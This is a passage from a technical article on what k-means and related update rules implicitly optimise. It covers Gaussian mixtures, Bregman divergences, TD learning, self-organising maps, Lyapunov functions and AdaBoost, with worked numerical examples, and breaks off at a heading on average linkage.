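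Groupings with nearly the same W can also differ a lot. Lederman and colleagues clustered 200 newsgroup posts into two groups with k-means and with Hartigan's method, keeping the best of 500 runs for each. W was only 0.13% higher for k-means, but k-means scored 0.27 for agreement with the true topics and Hartigan's method scored 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

### What "optimises" can mean

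The claim that k-means optimises W could mean that it never increases W, that it reaches a local minimum, or that it reaches the global minimum. Only the first is true for every dataset and every start. The stopping point is a local minimum with respect to tiny changes, unless there is a tie or an empty cluster, but moving a single point to another cluster can often lower W further. A particular run may reach the global minimum, but the algorithm cannot verify that it has.

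Never raising W is a weak requirement, because a program that returned its starting partition unchanged would also meet it. In Lederman and colleagues' noisy setting, k-means behaves almost like that program. W is an implicit objective only if the steps reliably lower it, which depends on the data as well as the rule. W qualifies on the news articles and most other data, because the loop can usually lower it a lot before stopping.

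A method can also reach lower values of W by accepting some moves that raise it. Clément and Steinerberger modified Hartigan's method to do this early in a run, with an allowance that shrinks as the run goes on. On artificial data with 20 coordinates and 25 well-separated clusters, the modified method's final W was on average between 17% and 24% lower than Hartigan's. It was slightly worse on the iris data with three clusters.

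## Other objectives that fit the same procedure

Quantities other than the within-cluster sum of squares, W, also fall as k-means runs. Some are W in another form, and others are different functions that fit only one of the two steps in each iteration.

### Other forms of W

K-means never raises W, so it never raises an increasing function of W either, such as the average squared distance W/N, its square root or the logarithm of W. These all rank groupings in the same order as W. The choice among them matters only for claims about amounts, such as the k-means++ guarantee that the expected W is within a certain factor of the minimum.

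The sum of squares also has a between-cluster form. Let $\bar{m}$ be the mean of the whole dataset. If every centre is at the mean $m_j$ of its $n_j$ points, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \bar{m} \rVert^2 = W + \sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j \lVert m_j - \bar{m} \rVert^2 .$$

The left side depends only on the data, so when W falls, the last term, the between-cluster sum of squares, rises by the same amount. For the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the total is 154. In the earlier run, W is 110.8 and the between-cluster sum is 43.2 after the first round, and W is 4 and the between-cluster sum is 150 after the second. Saying that k-means makes clusters compact is therefore the same as saying that it pushes cluster means apart, and no experiment on the loop could support one claim over the other.

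This equivalence holds over full rounds, but not for each step within a round. After the first assignment step, the centres are still at 0 and 1, and the between-cluster sum measured from those centres is 161. The mean step then lowers W but also cuts this sum to 43.2. The pairwise-distance form has a similar limitation because it depends only on the labels, so the mean step leaves it unchanged.

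### The limit of a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian mixture model treats each data point as a random draw from one of k bell-shaped clouds. In the simplest version, the clouds are equally likely and round, and they share a known variance σ², so only their centres are unknown. The standard way to fit the model is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first gives each point a share in every cloud, equal to the probability that the point came from that cloud. The second moves each centre to the average of all the points, weighted by their shares in that cloud.

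As the variance shrinks, each point's shares approach 0 or 1. With centres at 1 and 11, the point 2 has a share of about 8% in the farther cloud if σ is 4, but less than 1 in 20,000 if σ is 2. In *Revisiting k-means* (2011), Kulis and Jordan note that in the limit the two steps of EM become the assignment and mean steps of k-means. In *MAD-Bayes* (2012), Broderick and Kulis add that the negative log-likelihood, which EM lowers, approaches the k-means objective.

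Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026), in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, worked out how close the two objectives are. Rescaled by 2σ² and without its constant terms, the negative log-likelihood is

$$F_\sigma(c) = -2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

When every point is assigned to its nearest centre, W is at least $F_\sigma$ and at most $F_\sigma + 2N\sigma^2 \log k$. For six points, two clusters and σ = 0.1, W and $F_\sigma$ differ by at most about 0.08.

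Even when two objectives are this close, their algorithms can end in different places. Felix Arredondo and colleagues proved that an EM update approaches a k-means update exponentially fast if every point has a clear nearest centre. Without that condition, the two algorithms can reach different groupings, as they do in the earlier example with the points −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. K-means stops there with the point 0 tied between two centres. EM with a small variance, started from the same centres, splits the point 0 equally between the two clouds, which moves the centres to about −2.4 and 1.6. The point 0 is now nearer to the right-hand centre, so EM goes on to the best grouping.

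At larger variances the likelihood is clearly a different objective. If σ² exceeds the variance of the data in every direction, putting all the centres at the overall mean is a local optimum of the likelihood, so a fit can end with no clusters. For the six points, this happens when σ is above about 5.1.

K-means can also lower the likelihood. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1997) drew 10,000 points from two overlapping Gaussians centred at −2 and 2. They then ran a version of k-means that also fits the width of each cluster, starting from the true centres and widths. From the same start, EM would make only small adjustments to fit the sample. Hard assignment cuts off the tail of each Gaussian where the two overlap, so k-means moved the centres out to −2.13 and 2.13 and narrowed both widths. This lowered its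 own loss but made the mixture model fit the data worse.

One version of the likelihood matches W exactly. Kearns and colleagues score each point only by the density of the Gaussian it is assigned to. If the Gaussians are round with variance 1, the negative logarithm of that density is half the squared distance to the centre plus a constant, so the total is an increasing function of W without taking any limit. Felix Arredondo and colleagues also cite a 2019 derivation by Lücke and Forster that obtains Lloyd's algorithm exactly, as an approximate form of EM, without shrinking the variance.

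### Bregman divergences

The mean step fits a much larger family of objectives. Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, asked which penalties could replace squared distance in the k-means loop. Their answer was the Bregman divergences. Each of these comes from a function φ that is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that it always curves upwards:

$$d_\varphi(x, c) = \varphi(x) - \varphi(c) - \langle x - c, \nabla\varphi(c) \rangle .$$

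In one dimension, the divergence is the height of the curve φ above its tangent at c, measured at x. If φ(x) = x², it is (x − c)². Other choices of φ give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions, and the Itakura–Saito distance, which engineers use to compare speech signals.

For a cluster S of n points with mean m, every Bregman divergence satisfies

$$\sum_{x \in S} d_\varphi(x, c) = \sum_{x \in S} d_\varphi(x, m) + n\, d_\varphi(m, c),$$

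which generalises the identity behind the mean step. The last term is zero only when c equals m, so the mean is the best centre whatever φ is. This holds even when the total is not a convex function of the centre's position, where one might expect several competing minima. Banerjee and colleagues also report a converse. If the mean is always the best centre for some smooth penalty, that penalty must be a Bregman divergence.

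Someone who saw only the mean step could therefore not tell which of these divergences the objective uses. To switch from one to another, a programmer changes only the comparison in the assignment step. The same two-part proof then shows that the loop never raises the new total. Banerjee and colleagues call the stopping point "locally optimal", meaning only that neither step can lower the total. Li and colleagues call this a partial optimum.

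The assignment step does depend on the divergence. The table gives the boundary between centres at 1 and 11 for three divergences on the positive numbers.

| Divergence | Penalty for a point x and centre c | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | (x − c)² | 6 |
| Generalised I-divergence | x log(x/c) − x + c | 4.17 |
| Itakura–Saito distance | x/c − log(x/c) − 1 | 2.64 |

A point at 5 joins the left-hand cluster under squared distance and the right-hand cluster under the other two. A point at 3 joins the right-hand cluster only under Itakura–Saito.

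The assignment step is ambiguous in a different way, because any increasing function of distance would lead to the same choices. Suppose the objective is a sum of one smooth penalty per point, and both steps minimise it for any data. The mean step then requires the penalty to be a Bregman divergence, and the assignment step requires every boundary to lie midway between two centres, at right angles to the line joining them. Only squared distance meets both requirements, apart from a constant multiplier and terms that don't involve the centres. Outside this class, one can contrive other quantities that fall during a run.

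Squared distance still depends on the units of measurement. Expressing penguins' body mass in kilograms instead of grams divides the squared differences in mass by a million, which can change the clusters completely. The loop is the same in both cases, so how the user prepares the data determines part of the objective.

### Why plain distance fails

K-means does not minimise the sum of plain distances, even though the MMiDS Textbook's code compares plain distances. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 17, with k = 1 and the centre starting at 1, the mean step moves the centre to 5, which raises the sum of distances from 18 to 24.

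| Centre | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 18 |
| 5 | 194 | 24 |

The sum of squared distances falls by 64, which is four times the square of the distance the centre moved, consistent with the identity. The sum of plain distances rises by a third, because the one distant point pulls the mean away from the other three. Any centre between 1 and 2 is a median and would minimise the plain sum. To lower plain distance, a procedure would have to replace the mean step with a median step, at least in one dimension.

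### The objective and the user's purpose

W was the noise Lloyd wanted to reduce, so a low W was his goal in itself. When people use k-means to find groups, a low W is useful only if it goes with a good grouping.

The two differ most clearly over the number of clusters. The minimum of W falls as k grows and reaches zero when every point has its own centre. In *Ground truth clustering is not the optimum clustering*, Absalom Bautista, Hrga and colleagues (2023) computed exact minima for 24 small datasets. For the iris flowers, the minimum drops from 152 with two clusters to 79, 57 and 47 with three, four and five. Because adding clusters never raises the minimum, users have to choose k by some other means. They may know it in advance, as when reducing an image to a fixed number of colours, or may try several values and judge the results by another criterion.

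DP-means, a variant of k-means, requires the user to choose a distance threshold λ instead of k. Kulis and Jordan derived it by taking the small-variance limit of a mixture model with no fixed number of components. According to *Simple approximate MAP Inference for Dirichlet processes* (2014), the algorithm opens a new cluster whenever a point is farther than λ from every existing centre, so a lower threshold gives more clusters.

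Even with the right k, the lowest W can belong to the wrong grouping. For example, suppose there are two parallel rows of 11 points, with the points in each row 1 unit apart and the rows 3 units apart. Most people would group the points by row, which gives W = 220, but cutting across both rows near the middle gives W = 104.5. Long clusters increase W because the squared distances along their length add up.

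Clusters of unequal size cause a similar problem. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 20, together with 25 and 26. Cutting at the only wide gap, between 20 and 25, gives W = 770.5, whereas cutting between 11 and 12 gives only about 351. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) makes the general point that a gap wide enough for one set of clusters may be too narrow for another, because W also depends on the sizes of the clusters.

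Equal cluster sizes are not part of the k-means objective. Luo and Mixon (2025) note in *BalLOT* that minimising W often gives clusters of different sizes when the user needs equal ones. They add equal sizes as a constraint, so the ordinary assignment step no longer applies.

Kearns and colleagues explain how balance enters. They analyse hard assignment to two clusters, each with its own probability model, and show that the expected loss per point is a constant plus

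$$w_0\, \mathrm{KL}(Q_0 \Vert P_0) + w_1\, \mathrm{KL}(Q_1 \Vert P_1) - H(w_0).$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the two clusters' shares of the data, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are the distributions of the points in them, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the models. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergences measure how badly each model fits its own cluster. The last term, the entropy of the split, is largest when each cluster has half the data. The loss can therefore fall because the models fit better or because the split is more even. It can fall even if one of these gets worse, as long as the other improves by more.

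Two experiments by Kearns and colleagues, again using the version of k-means that fits widths, show fit and balance being traded in opposite directions. In the first, all 10,000 points came from one Gaussian centred at 0, and the second model started far away at 100. The initial split was almost completely uneven, and the fit was nearly perfect. K-means ended with centres at −0.77 and 0.82 and 51% of the data in one cluster, giving up some fit to split a single natural group more evenly. When the researchers let the algorithm weight the two models unequally, the reward for balance disappeared and nearly all the data ended up in one cluster.

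The other experiment had three groups, centred at −10, 0 and 10, with half the data in the middle one. K-means started from an even split that cut the middle group in two. It ended with the left and middle groups together, so one cluster held 75% of the data. EM, from the same start, kept the middle group divided between its two Gaussians. The ordinary k-means objective, W, is also lower with the middle group whole, at about 17.7 per point compared with 21.9 when the group is cut in half. K-means reliably improves only the combination of balance and fit. A run can make either one worse, so neither is an implicit objective of k-means by itself.

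### Does a lower W recover known groups?

The best evidence that a lower W gives better groupings comes from data that suit the objective. In *HG-means*, Gribel and Vidal generated datasets of 50,000 points from 20 to 200 overlapping round Gaussians and compared their algorithm with the best of 500 k-means runs. They scored each result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for chance. With 100 groups and 500 coordinates, the best k-means run had a W 15.6% higher than that of HG-means and scored 0.60, while HG-means scored 0.98. The average gap in W over all their datasets was only 4.87%, but the groupings often differed a lot, because a small excess in W can come from a few misplaced centres that each merge or split whole groups.

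The benefit depended on how much information the data contained. With 200 groups and only 20 coordinates, HG-means again reached the lowest W, but its score was 0.41, compared with 0.40 for k-means. The groups overlapped so much that better optimisation could not separate them.

*Deep Transformation-Invariant Clustering* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a variant of k-means that can transform each cluster's typical image before comparing it with a new one. Over 100 runs from different starts on images of handwritten digits, runs with a lower loss recovered the digits better, with two exceptions.

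Absalom Bautista and colleagues tested the objective more directly, using 12 real and 12 artificial datasets that came with labels. They computed exact minima, so a poor match with the known groups could not be caused by an algorithm stopping too early. The table gives some of their results with k set to the number of known groups.

| Dataset | W of the known groups | Minimum W | Adjusted Rand index at the minimum |
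|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 89 | 79 | 0.73 |
| Sonar echoes | 352 | 281 | 0.01 |
| Skin diseases | 71,575 | 11,698 | 0.03 |
| Three spirals (artificial) | 30,109 | 12,287 | −0.01 |

On six of the 12 real datasets, the index at the minimum was below 0.2. The match was very close only when the known groups were compact and well separated, and it was perfect for one artificial pair of Gaussians. For the irises, an algorithm that started from the true species and lowered W to its minimum would make the grouping less accurate. The skin disease result is probably due to the units, because one column is age in years while most of the others grade symptoms from 0 to 3. The clusters with the lowest W are therefore likely to be little more than age bands.

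These results don't conflict with Gribel and Vidal's. Reducing W helps when the groups are the kind that W describes, and does little or nothing when they form spirals or correspond to diagnoses. The labels are also an imperfect standard, because someone assigned a class to each item separately, and those classes need not form clusters in the measurements. Most users have no labels to check against. *Strong bounds for large-scale Minimum Sum-of-Squares Clustering* (2025) points out that the lack of known groups is the reason for clustering.

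## Testing whether an update rule has any objective

The proofs about k-means all start from a candidate objective, the within-cluster sum of squares W, and check that the steps lower it. An unfamiliar update rule comes with no candidate to check. Trying functions one by one can never show that the rule lacks an objective, because the right function may be one not yet tried. For smooth rules, calculus provides a test that doesn't require a candidate.

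### The symmetry test

Suppose a rule adjusts n numbers, $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n$, by repeatedly adding a small multiple of $g(\theta)$, a smooth function with n components. If the rule is gradient descent on some function f, then $g_i = -\partial f / \partial \theta_i$. Differentiating f twice gives the same result in either order, so

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial \theta_i} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

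In other words, the matrix of partial derivatives of g is symmetric. A single unequal pair of mirrored entries proves that the rule is not gradient descent on any objective. An observer can test for this without knowing the formula for g, by nudging $\theta_j$ and recording the change in $g_i$, then nudging $\theta_i$ and recording the change in $g_j$.

Symmetry is also sufficient if g is smooth on the whole space, or on any region without holes. One can then construct f by setting it to zero at a starting point and adding up −g along a path to every other point. Symmetry ensures that all paths to a point give the same total. If the region has a hole, paths on opposite sides of it can give different totals. For example, a rule that moves a point (x, y) in the direction $(-y, x)/(x^2 + y^2)$ has a symmetric matrix everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. Yet the rule moves the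 point in circles around the origin, so an objective would have to decrease all the way round a circle and still return to its original value, which is impossible.

K-means fails the test if we apply it directly to the centres' movements. In one example, the data lie on a line from 0 to 1, with density proportional to position, and the boundary between two centres is at 0.5. Nudging the right-hand centre shifts the boundary, which moves the left-hand cluster's mean by 0.33 times the nudge, whereas nudging the left-hand centre moves the right-hand mean by only 0.19 times the nudge. The asymmetry disappears if we multiply each centre's movement by its cluster's share of the data, because the products are the slopes of half the average cost. A failed test therefore rules out plain gradient descent, but a rescaled version of the rule may still pass.

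### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a widely used rule that fails the test in a way that no such rescaling can repair. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as it moves between states. The value of a state is the total reward that the program can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. TD learning keeps an estimate V(s) for each state s. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

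$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \right),$$

where α is a small learning rate. If the estimates are correct, the bracket is zero on average. Otherwise the update reduces the gap by changing the estimate for s only.

Consider three states that always follow one another in the order A, B, C, A, with a reward of 1 for leaving C and γ = 0.9. The true values are about 2.99 for A, 3.32 for B and 3.69 for C. The program spends a third of its time in each state, so the average update is $g(V) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R - (I - \gamma P)V\right)$, where R lists the rewards and P is the matrix of transition probabilities. Apart from a minus sign, the matrix of partial derivatives is

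$$\tfrac{1}{3}(I - \gamma P) = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\gamma & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -\gamma \\ -\gamma & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry in row A and column B is −γ/3 because the update for A uses the estimate for B, but the entry in row B and column A is zero because the update for B doesn't use the estimate for A. Multiplying each state's update by its own positive factor, as in k-means, cannot make these entries equal, because the zero stays zero and the other entry stays nonzero.

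If the average update pointed down the slope of some function, that function would have to return to its starting value after any closed path. Suppose V(A) and V(B) both start at 0. V(B) rises to 1, then V(A) rises to 1, then V(B) falls back to 0, and finally V(A) falls back to 0. Adding up the slopes along this path, the function would end 0.3 lower than it began, even though V(A) and V(B) are back where they started, so no such function exists.

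Each single update is still a gradient step: if the target r + γV(s′) is held fixed, the update moves V(s) down the gradient of half the squared difference between V(s) and the target. But the target changes as the estimates change, so *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) treats TD learning as optimisation of a function that differs at every iteration. In k-means, by contrast, both steps lower the same function, W.

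### A gradient split in two

There is nevertheless one fixed function closely related to the TD update. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, consider estimates that are linear in their parameters. Let e(s) be the difference between the current estimate for s and the estimate at which the average update is zero. In the three-state cycle, that is the error in V(s). Let π(s) be the share of time spent in s. Their function is

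$$f = (1 - \gamma) \sum_s \pi(s)\, e(s)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{s, s'} \pi(s) P(s, s') \left( e(s') - e(s) \right)^2 .$$

The first sum is the mean squared error. The second measures how much the error changes from one state to the next.

The average update is −Be for some matrix B, and the gradient of f is 2Ae for a symmetric matrix A. Liu and Olshevsky proved that $B + B^T = 2A$ and call such an update a splitting of the gradient. It follows that $e^T B e = e^T A e$, so the average update makes exactly as much progress towards the solution as a descent step using half the gradient of f. The update may also have a sideways component that gradient descent on f lacks. In the three-state cycle, the errors spiral in towards zero.

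The splitting let Liu and Olshevsky reuse convergence proofs for gradient descent almost unchanged. Earlier error bounds grew without limit as γ approached 1. They showed that this growth affects only the average level of the estimates, not the differences between states' values.

The sideways movement vanishes if the chain of states is reversible, meaning that in the long run moves from s to s′ are as frequent as moves from s′ to s. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that the average update is then exactly a gradient step on f, up to a factor of a half. The three-state example becomes reversible if the program is equally likely to go either way round the triangle. The matrix then has 1/3 on the diagonal and −γ/6 everywhere else, which is the matrix A of the one-way cycle. As a function of the errors, f is therefore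 the same in both cases, but the average update descends it directly only in the two-way case.

Ollivier explains that the slope of f has two parts for each transition, one from the earlier state's estimate and one from the later state's, and the TD update contains only the first. In a reversible chain, the opposite transitions supply the missing part. The result also covers nonlinear estimates such as neural networks, for which TD learning can otherwise diverge. But reversibility is a strong condition, because the program must be able to undo every move. Ollivier expects it mainly in navigation problems, where the program directly picks the next place to go.

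A programmer could not compute f during TD learning, because f depends on the true values that the algorithm is used to estimate. W is easier to monitor, since it depends only on the data and the current clusters.

A rule can pass the symmetry test even if the function it descends is not a sensible one to minimise. Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, tests TD methods on a standard problem in which two states have estimates θ and 2θ. Suppose there are no rewards and training uses only the transition from the first state to the second. Each update then adds α(2γ − 1)θ to θ, so with γ = 0.9 the estimates grow without limit, although both true values are zero. Because there is only one parameter, the matrix has one entry and is automatically symmetric, so the rule is exact gradient descent on a function, −0.4θ², which has no minimum.

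### Self-organising maps

The self-organising map adds one feature to online k-means, and that feature removes the objective. Cottrell, Fort and Pagès (2007), in *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm*, credit it to Teuvo Kohonen, who presented it in 1982 as a model of how neural connections organise themselves. The map has a set of units with fixed places on a line or grid, and each unit s also has a centre $w_s$ in the same space as the data. When a data point v arrives, the unit r with the nearest centre is the winner, and every unit moves according to

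$$w_s \leftarrow w_s + \varepsilon\, h(r, s)\,(v - w_s).$$

Here ε is a learning rate, and the neighbourhood function h(r, s) is 1 for the winner and smaller for units farther from it on the grid. Because neighbours move together, units close on the grid end up with centres close in the data. People use the result to display high-dimensional data on a flat grid.

If only the winner moves, the rule is online k-means with a preset learning rate, and Cottrell and colleagues give its objective as half the expected squared distance from a data point to the nearest centre. Once neighbours move too, a map with three units is enough to break the symmetry. Suppose the units lie on a line with centres at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and h is 1/2 for adjacent units and 0 for the two end units. Moving the third centre slightly shifts the boundary between the second and third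 units' winning regions, which changes the average update to the first centre at a rate of 0.125ε per unit moved, whereas moving the first centre changes the average update to the third at a rate of 0.175ε.

Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, proved that in general no single energy function (their term for an objective that the rule descends) generates the map's average movement. The proof covers a line of units with evenly spread data, and it still holds if all the movements are multiplied by a common factor that depends on the centres' positions. It doesn't allow a separate factor for each unit, which the k-means mean step needs. They found one energy function per unit instead. Each unit moves down the slope of its own function on average, but this can raise other units' functions, and the units together don't follow the slope of the sum.

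An update rule can have a predictable end point without being gradient descent, and the map in one dimension is an example. Cottrell and colleagues review proofs that its centres fall into order along the line with probability one, and that from an ordered start they converge to a single arrangement for a wide range of data distributions. The first result requires a constant learning rate and the second a shrinking one.

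The asymmetry comes entirely from the boundaries. With a finite dataset, a small enough change to the centres moves no point across a boundary, so the matrix is symmetric and the map has an energy function, the sum of squared distances from each point to all the centres, weighted by h. However, as *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* notes, this function jumps when a boundary passes over a data point. W has no such jumps, because a point on a boundary is equally far from both centres. In the map, that point may be equally far from two possible winners but at different distances from their neighbours.

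Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, showed how to remove the jumps. They proved that the average movement is a gradient only if the quantity that determines the winner is the same one that the movement reduces. The winner should therefore be the unit with the smallest neighbourhood-weighted error, not the one with the nearest centre. Heskes (1999), in *Energy functions for self-organizing maps*, returned to this version, and Gepperth and Pfülb (2020), in *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models*, write its energy function as

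$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_r \sum_s h(r, s)\, \lVert x_n - w_s \rVert^2 .$$

If h is zero for every unit except the winner, L is the k-means cost divided by N.

The new rule changes the winner for some points but keeps the same movement formula. In the three-unit map, a data point at 0.55 is nearest to the second centre, at 0.3, but the third unit wins under the new rule because its weighted error is 0.154 and the second unit's is 0.225. The main drawback that Heskes and Kappen mention is the extra computation needed to find the winner.

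According to Gepperth and Pfülb, the original map approximates this rule very closely. The two become identical once the neighbourhood shrinks to just the winner, as it usually does late in training. So two almost identical programs can differ in whether they have an exact objective. Failing the symmetry test is weak evidence of how a rule will behave, because a small change to the rule may be enough to make it pass.

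### Lyapunov functions

A weaker test is whether there is a quantity that never increases as the process runs. Mathematicians call this quantity a Lyapunov function, and it is strict if it falls whenever the process is not at rest. The process can take any downhill path, however indirect. For a rule that moves in the direction g, a smooth function f is a strict Lyapunov function if $\nabla f \cdot g < 0$ wherever g is not zero.

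W is a Lyapunov function for k-means, and it is strict except when there are ties. In the three-state cycle, the sum of squared errors is a Lyapunov function for the average TD update, because the splitting result guarantees progress towards the true values. Individual TD updates are noisy and can increase this sum. Mathematicians usually handle the noise by studying the differential equation that follows the average update, as Karmakar does.

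A Lyapunov function need not be smooth. For one-dimensional self-organising maps, Erwin and colleagues discuss the number of places where the centres switch between rising and falling along the line of units. This number never increases if the winner and its immediate neighbours all move the same fraction of the way to the input. For other common choices of the neighbourhood function h, it sometimes increases, which several authors had overlooked.

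Knowing a Lyapunov function is useful because, as Wiskott and Sejnowski (1998) point out in *Constrained Optimization for Neural Map Formation*, a process that has one cannot settle into an endless cycle or into chaos. They add that the terms of an objective are often easier to interpret than the update rule itself. Finding a Lyapunov function can take ingenuity, as it did for Lion, a method for training neural networks that an automated search discovered.

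### Why the weaker test can be too easy

The Lyapunov test is weak because some quantity nearly always passes it. Any deterministic procedure that always halts lowers the number of steps it has left. In the earlier k-means run on the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the number of rounds left falls from three to two to one to zero, counting the last round, which changes no labels. This number seems to meet the definition of an implicit objective, because the loop reliably lowers it and never computes it.

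K-means lowers its number of remaining steps as it runs, but so does every other program that halts, whatever its purpose. For example, a loop could repeatedly move one point to whichever cluster raises W most, and stop when no move can raise it. This loop makes the groupings as bad as it can, yet it lowers its number of remaining steps just as reliably as k-means does.

The stricter requirement of steepest descent also becomes a weak test if one is free to choose how to measure distance. The steepest direction is the one in which a function falls most per unit of distance, so it depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distances and angles. In k-means, the mean step is steepest descent on the cost if each centre's squared movement is multiplied by the number of points in its cluster. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov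 function is a gradient system* that any such equation is, away from its rest points, steepest descent on its Lyapunov function under some metric.

*Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, a later paper by Bárta, gives a short proof. At each point, the proof splits any possible movement into a part along the process's own direction and a part that leaves the Lyapunov function unchanged. It then defines a metric that makes these two parts perpendicular and sets the length of the first so that the gradient matches the process exactly. Because this metric is built from the process itself, describing the process as steepest descent under it adds nothing to the fact that the Lyapunov function falls.

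The construction can fail at rest points. Bárta shows that no such metric extends to a rest point if the matrix of partial derivatives there is invertible and has complex eigenvalues, at least for twice-differentiable Lyapunov functions. Complex eigenvalues typically make the process spiral. The three-state TD cycle has them, at about 0.48 ± 0.26i for γ = 0.9, so its average update is steepest descent under some metric everywhere except at its rest point, the true values. The two-way walk has a symmetric matrix, so its eigenvalues are real and the ordinary metric works everywhere.

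A free choice of metric also causes the opposite problem, because one objective can then produce many different processes. Wiskott and Sejnowski used changes of coordinates to turn a single objective into different models of how brain connections grow. For example, if a connection has strength w = q²/4, gradient descent in q follows a different path from gradient descent in w on the same objective. It multiplies the rate of change of w by w, so weak connections change slowly.

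A theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978 shows that Lyapunov functions are very common. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) gives a modern account. Conley proved that continuous motion on a compact space has a Lyapunov function that is constant along recurrent motion and falls along all other motion. A state is recurrent here if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Later authors extended the result to processes that move in discrete steps, and to many spaces that are not compact.

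One of Lewis's examples is a quantity x that grows from near 0 towards 1 at the rate x(1 − x), the standard model of a population approaching its limit. The function 1 − x falls throughout, so the population "minimises" its remaining room for growth. A frictionless pendulum repeats every swing exactly, so its Conley function stays constant. Conley's theorem covers both cases, because a falling function may show only that a process doesn't return to where it was. Together with the theorem of Bárta and colleagues, it comes close to implying that every smooth process is steepest descent on some function, except in its recurrent motion.

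### What makes the k-means cost informative

If almost every process lowers something, saying that k-means lowers W is informative only because of what W is. W has a short definition that doesn't refer to k-means, and one can calculate it for any grouping without running the algorithm. Calculating "rounds left", by contrast, requires running the loop and counting. Conley's theorem guarantees that a function exists, but it may have no simple formula for a given process.

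A stronger reason than brevity for treating W as the objective of k-means is that W is defined independently of the loop. Hartigan's method and gradient descent also lower W, by different routes, and an exact solver finds its minimum, so we can use W to compare the results of all these programs on one scale. Each program has its own count of steps left to run, and we would learn nothing about the groupings by comparing those counts. Brevity alone is a weak argument because "steps left to run" is also a short phrase, and the k-means loop takes only five lines, so describing it by W doesn't save much space.

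W can also be used to predict how k-means will group new data. Suppose the last of the six points moves from 12 to 43. The old grouping, {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 43}, now has a W of about 707, while putting 43 in a cluster of its own gives only 110.8. We can therefore predict, before running k-means, that 43 will probably end up alone and the two tight groups will merge. Starting from centres at 0 and 1, k-means reaches the old grouping in its second round, then moves on and stops at the one with the lower W.

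An observer could make up an objective for k-means by recording a run, listing the groupings in the order they appeared, and giving each a lower score than the one before. The scores fall at every step of the recorded run, but the list has no score for a grouping of new points, so the objective fails on new data. To guard against such after-the-fact objectives, one can write the candidate objective down first and then test it on new data and new starting centres.

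W does not predict which of several stopping points a run will reach. An objective can therefore explain some of a rule's behaviour without explaining all of it. Liu and Olshevsky's function, for example, has a short formula and correctly identifies where TD learning will end up in the three-state cycle. But on its own it cannot distinguish the one-way cycle from the two-way walk, even though the errors spiral only in the one-way cycle.

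## Objectives discovered after the algorithm was in use

Steinhaus, Lloyd and MacQueen all had the sum of squares in mind before they had a procedure, but other algorithms were in use for years before anyone worked out what they optimise. Researchers have since identified objectives for several of them, and sometimes found that the designers' stated objective was incomplete or wrong.

### AdaBoost

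AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and all examples start with equal weight. In each round, the program trains a simple classifier h on the weighted examples and finds r, the share of the total weight on examples that h gets wrong. It gives h a vote of size $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$. It then multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by $\exp(\alpha)$ and the other weights by $\exp(-\alpha)$, so the mistakes count for more in training the next classifier. The final prediction is the sign of F(x), the sum of all the votes.

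Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, showed that these rounds lower the exponential loss, $\sum_i \exp(-y_i F(x_i))$. Up to a common factor, an example's weight is its current term in this sum. Adding the vote αh therefore multiplies the sum by

$$(1-r)\exp(-\alpha) + r\exp(\alpha),$$

and AdaBoost's formula for α gives exactly the minimum. If r is 0.3, α is about 0.42 and the loss falls by about 8%.

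Freund and Schapire's proofs for AdaBoost already used the exponential loss, summed over the training examples, as an upper bound on the number of training mistakes. Treating this sum as an objective let others derive new boosting methods by substituting a different loss. But minimising the exponential loss does not fully explain why AdaBoost predicts well. Schapire later gave an example in which different procedures reach equally low exponential loss but make very different numbers of mistakes on new data.

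### Average linkage

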